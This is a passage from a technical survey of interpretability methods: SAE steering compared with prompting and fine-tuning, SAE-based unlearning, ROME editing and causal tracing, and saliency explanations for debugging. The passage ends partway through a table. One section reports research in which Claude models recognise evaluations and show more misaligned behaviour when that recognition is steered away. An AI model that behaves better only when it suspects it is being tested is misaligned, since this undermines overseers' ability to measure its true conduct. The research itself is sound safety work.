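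Better detection scores also don't guarantee a better monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their wording to the defence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 was not necessarily identifying malicious content. In another case, a model that predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful once it was allowed to intervene.

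## Whether sparse-autoencoder features steer models or remove knowledge better than simple methods

Results on detection don't establish how well SAE latents steer, because a detector only reads a model's activations, while steering changes them. In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Anthropic researchers used a latent to steer a Claude model towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering with SAE latents is attractive because an SAE already contains directions for thousands of concepts, without anyone having to collect examples of each one. The obvious alternatives are prompting for the concept, fine-tuning the model, or steering with a direction computed from labelled examples.

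### Steering with a latent and scoring the result

Besides adding a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the activation, researchers can steer by clamping, which means fixing the latent at a chosen value c. The SAE computes its latents as usual, the researcher replaces the value hⱼ with c, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The researcher then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place. Because the decoder only adds up weighted columns, all of this amounts to

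x + (c − hⱼ)Dⱼ

where Dⱼ is the latent's column in the decoder. If a "France" latent has the value 3 and the researcher clamps it to 100, the activation gains 97 times the "France" direction. Clamping it to 0 removes the direction. Clamping therefore differs from plain addition only in that the size of the push depends on how active the latent already was.

The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which a model continues the words "She saw a" while being steered with a latent for hair. Weak steering had no visible effect, moderate steering produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and strong steering produced the word "hair" over and over. A test that only counted mentions of hair would have favoured the strong steering, so a useful score must also measure the quality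 of the text.

The usual scoring method comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. A second language model reads each steered response and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it is related to the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

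It also runs from 0 to 2, but a 0 on any one part makes the whole score 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0 rather than their ordinary average of 1.33. So a method can't score well if it repeats one word or ignores the user.

### Prompting against steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for the latents in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept, at a total cost of less than a cent.

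For each concept and method, the researchers steered the model's responses to ten ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction. They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. A separate detection test measured how well each method distinguished passages that expressed the concept from passages that did not, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

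These are the averages over the two models and four layers.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
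| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction per concept from the training examples. The direction is trained both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example responses. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came close to fine-tuning. Difference in means beat the SAE latent on about 60% of concepts, but both scored poorly. Prompting's lead grew on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and no steering method exceeded 0.63.

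Better detection does not guarantee better steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as for a classifier that only counts words, but steering did not improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors, yet it steered worse than the SAE latents.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering, as a toy activation with two numbers shows. Suppose the first number is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, plus some random noise, and the second number contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which may represent something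 else in the model. Difference in means gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a related point about SAEs. The encoder weights are good for detecting a concept, but the decoder column better reflects how the model represents it, so researchers steer with the decoder.

It is debatable how fair AxBench is to SAEs. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but a developer who wants a certain behaviour can use that advantage too. The supervised methods had 144 examples of each concept, while an SAE latent chosen by its label had none, although training the SAE had taken far more compute. The concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. But an automatic procedure wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues say it favours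 individual words and misses abstract ideas. They accept that bad labels explain at least part of the result.

### Choosing better latents

Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents because they chose latents by labels that describe only what activates them. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words.

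To tell the two apart, they multiply a latent's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the model's next-word predictions. They take the listed token that now ranks highest and compute

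(1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. They then subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. If a token ranks 1,000th out of 250,000, the first factor is still 0.996, so the score mostly measures probability.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers, and few latents scored highly on both. One early latent activated on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it had little effect until it was strong enough to make the model repeat "school". The hair latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

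Arad and colleagues then discarded latents with low output scores. With a strict cut-off, the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation roughly doubled, while discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. AxBench is a better check because its judge looks for the concept named in the label. They ran it on the 9B model and compared their results with Wu and colleagues' figures.

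| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement that they say makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but much of it came before they selected any features. At layer 31, their rerun without selection scored 0.387, compared with 0.140 in the original, and selection added only 0.083. The rerun used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they acknowledge that a language model may be an unstable judge. Their table doesn't include new scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA or difference in means, which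 might also have risen under the new judge. Within their own setup, selection still raised the SAE score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

The selected averages also seem to cover only concepts whose latents passed the cut-off. If the latent for a concept fails, the output score helps people avoid steering with it but doesn't supply a good one. Prompting and difference in means work for any concept a person can describe or find examples of.

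Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels more than the latents. They relabeled the latents using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users attach tags such as "baseball" to their posts. For each latent-tag pair, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They then removed rare tags, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each of 11 forums.

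With labels from several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the remaining shortfall was in how well the steered model wrote and followed its instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products. If turning up a "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, that is good evidence for the label.

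Their results were only modestly worse when they ran the procedure without the output score. Since their labels came from human tags, this suggests that accurate labels can provide much of the benefit that Arad and colleagues attribute to the output score.

The comparison with LoRA is somewhat weak because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, where it was measured on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange concepts than on the original ones, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The procedure also gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they need no labels. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts can use them to compute a difference in means, which would be the natural baseline.

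### Steering with many latents at once

SAEs tend to split a broad concept into several narrower latents, so a steering vector built from one latent may be incomplete. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combines hundreds of latents. Its method starts with examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour, as difference in means does, but runs the activations through an SAE and keeps only the latents that differ most between the two sets. The steering vector is the sum of those latents' decoder columns, each weighted by the latent's average value. In effect, the SAE filters the difference in means, which is meant to remove whatever is irrelevant to the behaviour.

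Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B compared four existing rules for choosing SAE latents with two steering vectors that use no SAE, the difference in means and a probe direction. The three tasks were handling knowledge conflicts, changing the sentiment of a text, and making text less toxic. On Llama, the success rate for sentiment was 38% without steering, 45% with difference in means, 48% with the probe, and 45% to 66% with the four SAE rules. For toxicity, the probe reached 71% and the best SAE rule 81%. On Gemma the gains were smaller, and for knowledge conflicts difference in means did slightly better than any SAE method.

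The paper's own method adds latents that score low but point in nearly the same direction as a high-scoring one, on the theory that they are pieces of the same concept. This raised the success rate by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. The paper also argues that the usual rules choose latents badly, partly because some random mixtures of high- and middle-ranked latents did better than the top 100. But it tested 32 such mixtures, and with that many, a few would probably do better by luck.

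The results are still the best evidence that an SAE can improve on a dense steering vector when both use the same labelled examples. The best SAE method beat both dense vectors in five of the six combinations of model and task. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the study tested several SAE methods against only two dense vectors, which gave the SAE methods more chances to win. Liu and colleagues also left out prompting and fine-tuning, which did best in AxBench. A company that wants less toxic replies could use either, so the study doesn't show whether such a company should use an SAE at all.

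### Removing knowledge

Researchers can also use an SAE to remove a concept instead of adding one. The aim of "unlearning" is for a model to lose dangerous knowledge while keeping everything else. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from two small models in Google's Gemma family. They tested the models on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy dataset, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

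Intervening on a single biology latent made a model fail some of the questions, with minimal effect on other subjects. Setting the latent to zero didn't work, so Farrell and colleagues scaled it negatively, which moved the activation away from the biology direction whenever the latent would have been active. If the latent had been the model's only source for a fact, zero should have been enough. The need for a negative value suggests that the knowledge was also present elsewhere, and that the intervention disrupted the model on biology questions more than it deleted knowledge.

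When Farrell and colleagues intervened on several latents at once to cover more topics, the unwanted side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that matching fine-tuning would require better SAEs or better ways of intervening on them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later made this experiment a test in SAEBench, so developers can measure whether new SAEs do better on it.

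Some later researchers have been more optimistic. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with clamping. In the same year, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues proposed CRISP, a method for "persistent" unlearning with SAEs. Persistence matters because clamping acts only while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the SAE and get the original model back. Orgad and colleagues rate SAE-based model editing, including work by Ashuach and colleagues, as high on both concreteness and validation. Researchers have also continued to study temporary unlearning, as in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

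Smith and colleagues cited Farrell and colleagues' work, AxBench, and their own harmful-intent study among their reasons for moving away from SAE research. They still saw some promise in unlearning for image-generating diffusion models.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

They also acknowledged one case in which SAEs clearly outperformed baselines. In 2024, Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a language model from writing regular expressions in its code. Regular expressions are patterns that programmers use to search text, for example to find email addresses. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method gave better control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities, or did less harm without giving weaker control.

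Smith and colleagues consider the setting niche. Regular expressions look unlike almost anything else, so an SAE can probably devote a latent to them easily. The task also suits the latent because a researcher can intervene only when it is active, which leaves most of the model's output unchanged. In AxBench, by contrast, the method has to introduce a concept into a response that would not otherwise mention it. The result may carry over to other habits that are easy to recognize from a few tokens, but it is weaker evidence about broad concepts such as harmful intent, for which Smith and colleagues failed to find good latents.

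### Steering a model that recognizes tests

According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The case is also good for comparing methods because Anthropic used both SAE latents and simple steering vectors.

SAEs helped reveal a problem without anyone having to guess in advance which concepts would matter. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that latents related to evaluations became active more often over the later stages of training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives two examples of concepts that grew stronger: "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Both were active when the model read a series of emails Anthropic had written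 to tempt it into blackmail.

Anthropic steered with some of these latents, and also with vectors from contrasting prompts, to suppress the recognition. Hua describes taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts like "the following is a fiction scenario" and "the following is a real scenario", which gives a direction for how real the situation seems. The Google DeepMind team reports that a vector from a single such pair of prompts was the best method, and that SAEs did not beat it.

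Hua and Transformer both describe the model saying much less often that it might be in a test, and misaligned behaviour rising in some cases. That is a more qualified result than a general rise from 0% to 8%, so the 8% is best read as a sign that the tests had been missing some misbehaviour, not as the model's true rate of it.

Steering also makes a model's behavior harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that every method made the model follow instructions less well as steering grew stronger, and a strongly steered model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The Google DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can check for the problem by pushing the activations equally hard in random directions and seeing whether the model misbehaves as much.

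Prompting and fine-tuning perform best in AxBench, but they are weaker options when a model suspects it is being tested. The model has little reason to believe a prompt that says the situation is real, and the prompt might make it more suspicious. Fine-tuning would need examples that the model can't tell from real use, which the Google DeepMind team considers very difficult to write, at least in the long run. Steering avoids both problems because it doesn't require convincing the model of anything.

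Anthropic tried the approach again with Claude Opus 4.5. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, describes attempts to inhibit its internal representations of evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

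## Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it

Editing a fact in a model's weights looks like a good test of an explanation, because researchers who know which part of a network holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle should be able to change that part and leave the rest alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with an editing method called ROME. Orgad and colleagues list ROME among the examples of interpretability that score high on both concreteness and validation. ROME's edits do work, but later experiments cast doubt on how much the explanation contributed.

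### Tracing one fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. Causal tracing is a way to find out which of these many activations matter for a particular answer. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

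1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researchers save its activation at every token and layer and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation they saved in the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

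If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is

tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces a very similar sentence. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some activation in a third run, also with noise, had raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would have been 0.461, half of what the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is.

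Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which was unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read its full name, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

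### Writing a new fact into one layer

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. A weight matrix W multiplies a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. The result is another vector, the value, which represents what the layer knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers need a matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v* for the Space Needle's key k* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

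Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The rest of the formula measures how much an incoming key resembles k*, and the layer adds that share of the difference to its output. For k*, the share is 1, so the output is exactly v*. The change has rank one because it can only add multiples of the single vector Λ.

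The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia and used it to reduce how much an edit changes the outputs for common keys. Suppose keys have only two numbers, the edited fact's key k* is (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first number more heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and the output for an unrelated key (1, 0) changes 0.25/1.25, or 20%, as much as the output for k*. Without C, it would change 50% as much.

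The researchers get k* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts that end with its name. They find v* by searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a landmark.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Some of the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL are shown below, as the percentage of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

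| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Facts about similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but corrupted many neighbouring ones, and a limited version of fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but it edits only one fact at a time, and in one direction. After an edit to the model's answer about the Space Needle, the model may still give the old answer to a question about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues meant ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. A LessWrong post, *But Is It Really in Rome?*, reports that after an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model brings up Rome more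 readily when the tower is mentioned than it had brought up Paris before the edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, which matched the average results of causal tracing. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### Comparing traces with edits, one fact at a time

An average can hide a great deal of variation between facts. If tracing points to layer 20 for one fact and layer 5 for another, an editor who trusts it should edit the first fact at layer 20 and the second at layer 5. Hase and colleagues tested whether this would help. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly, and used ROME to edit them at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

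rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.01 to 0.98, the score is about 0.98. They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, calculated as a share of the probability lost to noise. To measure it, they restored the MLP activations in five adjacent layers at once.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Someone who already knew which layer generally works best would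 therefore gain almost nothing from tracing the particular fact. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 changed them successfully.

The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain among the other layers. Most of the effect of layer choice probably came from ROME failing at the last layer. But the main finding doesn't depend on that figure. It also held on another dataset and another model, with a different localization method, and for scores that measured whether edits worked when the prompt was reworded and whether they damaged neighbouring facts.

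Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing might help with other kinds of edit, since erasing a fact might require knowing where it is stored even if overwriting it does not. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and replacing them with whatever the model had answered under noise. They did this with ROME, with a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and with two kinds of fine-tuning. In the task closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing helped most on this task, which has little practical use. Across all combinations of task and method, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

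These experiments covered only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions beyond that setting.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. If a report passes across ten desks, someone at the eighth can replace a figure and every later reader will believe the new one, even if the original came from another desk. Hase and colleagues suggest that facts in a model work similarly: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

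Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Hase's results fit that idea reasonably well. But if it's true, a successful edit at layer 6 can't be evidence that the fact was stored there, because the edit would have succeeded at layer 9 too. To support a claim about storage, researchers would at least need to show that edits work better at the claimed location than elsewhere.

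The traces could still be right, because tracing identifies the activations that carry information about an answer, while an editor wants to know which weights to change. Hase and colleagues argue that these are different questions. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's response to that token than to others. So tracing helped show where to edit in general, but not where to edit each particular fact.

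The problem affects more than ROME, since many researchers have tested claims about where a network stores something by editing that part and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example where this evidence looks strong even though the claim about location clearly fails. The test used the best edit that could be found at the location, so a badly designed edit doesn't explain the result.

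### Finding the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to the kind of localization it does. Tracing ranks parts of the model by their effect on the output, which favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues distinguish these from the earlier MLPs that look the fact up. An edit that changes only how the model expresses a fact leaves the fact in the model, and a differently worded question might still elicit it.

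They looked for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained linear probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers to be the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in parts chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), or at random. They also fine-tuned all the MLPs, and the whole model.

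In one experiment, researchers tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Part of the model trained | Forgotten athletes | Other athletes | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
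| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching seemed to work perfectly until the questions became multiple choice. Training only the lookup MLPs did best on the multiple-choice test, but only modestly better than training the whole model without localization. The task is also easy to pass by accident, because every athlete the model was meant to forget plays basketball and none of the others do. A model that just stopped answering "basketball" would do well on all three athlete columns.

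Another experiment is harder to pass this way. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give each one a wrong sport. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often when the researchers edited the lookup MLPs than when they edited any other part they tried. This is the best evidence in the study that understanding a mechanism can improve an edit.

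The researchers also tested whether the old knowledge could return by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But an appendix describes the results for the whole model, all MLPs and randomly chosen parts as competitive with those for the lookup MLPs. The relearning test is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup method. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test could barely distinguish between the methods.

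### Facts in a known place

Neither study could verify its localization, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later used controlled experiments to test the assumption that changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that the assumption doesn't hold.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store certain facts. They continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the models trained on text about someone, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. The researchers then tested whether unlearning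 methods could remove the details of people in three of the groups and keep the rest.

The researchers measured a method's precision by AUROC, here the chance that a weight holding the details to be forgotten shows more sign of the method's changes than a weight that doesn't. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely better than chance. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, did no better. A simple method scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights it should change. Judged only by what the models wrote, SimNPO removed the addresses almost as well as the simple method.

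The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the addresses. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then prompted it repeatedly for the forgotten ones. They recovered many from AlphaEdit's models, fewer from SimNPO's, and the fewest from the models edited in the right place. For numerical details such as phone numbers, though, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as editing in the right place did.

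LACUNA shows that knowing the right location can make unlearning more durable, but not that anyone can find it in an ordinary model. The random scatter of weights is artificial, and a method that picks whole layers could never match it. But Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the parts that such methods can edit, and found no improvement. They accept that ordinary models may not keep a memory in any small set of weights. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which avoids having to search for it later.

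The value of localization may also depend on what researchers want to remove. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that many unlearning studies report a large advantage for localization over choosing parts at random, contrary to its own results on further training. It attributes the difference to those studies mostly removing factual knowledge, which depends on MLPs and tends to stay in the same place as a model trains, while skills that depend on attention move around more. Attention-based skills can still have a location at a given moment. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling particular attention heads removed particular capabilities, although the purpose was to locate the capabilities, not to remove them reliably.

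### Fine-tuning and prompting as competitors

ROME's original advantage over fine-tuning now looks much weaker. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that earlier studies had implemented fine-tuning badly. With those flaws corrected, fine-tuning a chosen part of the network significantly outperformed the leading editing methods, and it handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. Location still mattered, but it was chosen by comparing results at different positions, which doesn't require a theory of where the model stored the old fact. This is consistent with Hase's finding that some layers are simply better to edit than others.

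Keeping a model's answers up to date often doesn't require changing its weights. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared ROME and several later editors with retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval did far better on large numbers of factual updates, though it needed more computation for each answer. Among methods that needed equal computation per answer, continued fine-tuning beat the specialized editors when there were many updates. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) also argues for supplying new facts in context rather than editing. Retrieval is much less useful for unlearning, because the old knowledge stays in the weights.

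Edits can also fade when a model is later fine-tuned for another purpose. Wen (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models forget edited facts much more easily than facts from their original training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning generally weakens edits, with a few exceptions. It suggests that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because the method protects existing knowledge by writing new facts in directions that knowledge doesn't use. Later training can overwrite those directions without hurting the model's performance on its other tasks. Wen found that freezing the layers associated with an edit helped the model retain it. Researchers know which layers to freeze because they chose them when they made the edit.

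## Whether explanations help to find errors in data and classifiers

Explanations should be more useful for debugging than for fact editing, because engineers often don't know what is wrong with a model. One common fault is reliance on a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a hospital X-rayed emergency patients, many of whom have fractures, on one machine and everyone else on another, a model could score well by recognizing the machine. It would score equally well on test images from the same hospital, so the fault would appear only when another hospital used the model.

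A readable explanation should expose the fault earlier. If it shows that the model depends on the corner where the scanner prints its settings, a radiologist will know that something is wrong without seeing images from anywhere else. This assumes that the explanation includes the cue, and that the reader notices it and draws the right conclusion.

### Whether people notice a faulty image classifier

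In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both assumptions on saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each pixel of an image. The simplest score is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they removed the animals, the classifier still told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps highlighted the background, so they did include the cue the classifier used.

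The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound. The others had learned a background cue, had been trained on wrong labels, had lost the trained weights of their top layer, or were given breeds that were not in their training data.

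Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model and 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants reported that the second model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended that model anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The task may explain this, since people who know dogs can spot a wrong breed without a heat map. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions so much in a field they know nothing about.

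The 2022 study was larger, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers built models that relied on planted cues, such as a small text tag or a pattern of stripes. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to an image switched the prediction to the class associated with it more than 85% of the time. They told a randomly chosen group that such cues might be present and did not tell the rest.

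The study compared SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV and influence functions with a control condition that showed only predictions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
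|---|---|---|---|---|
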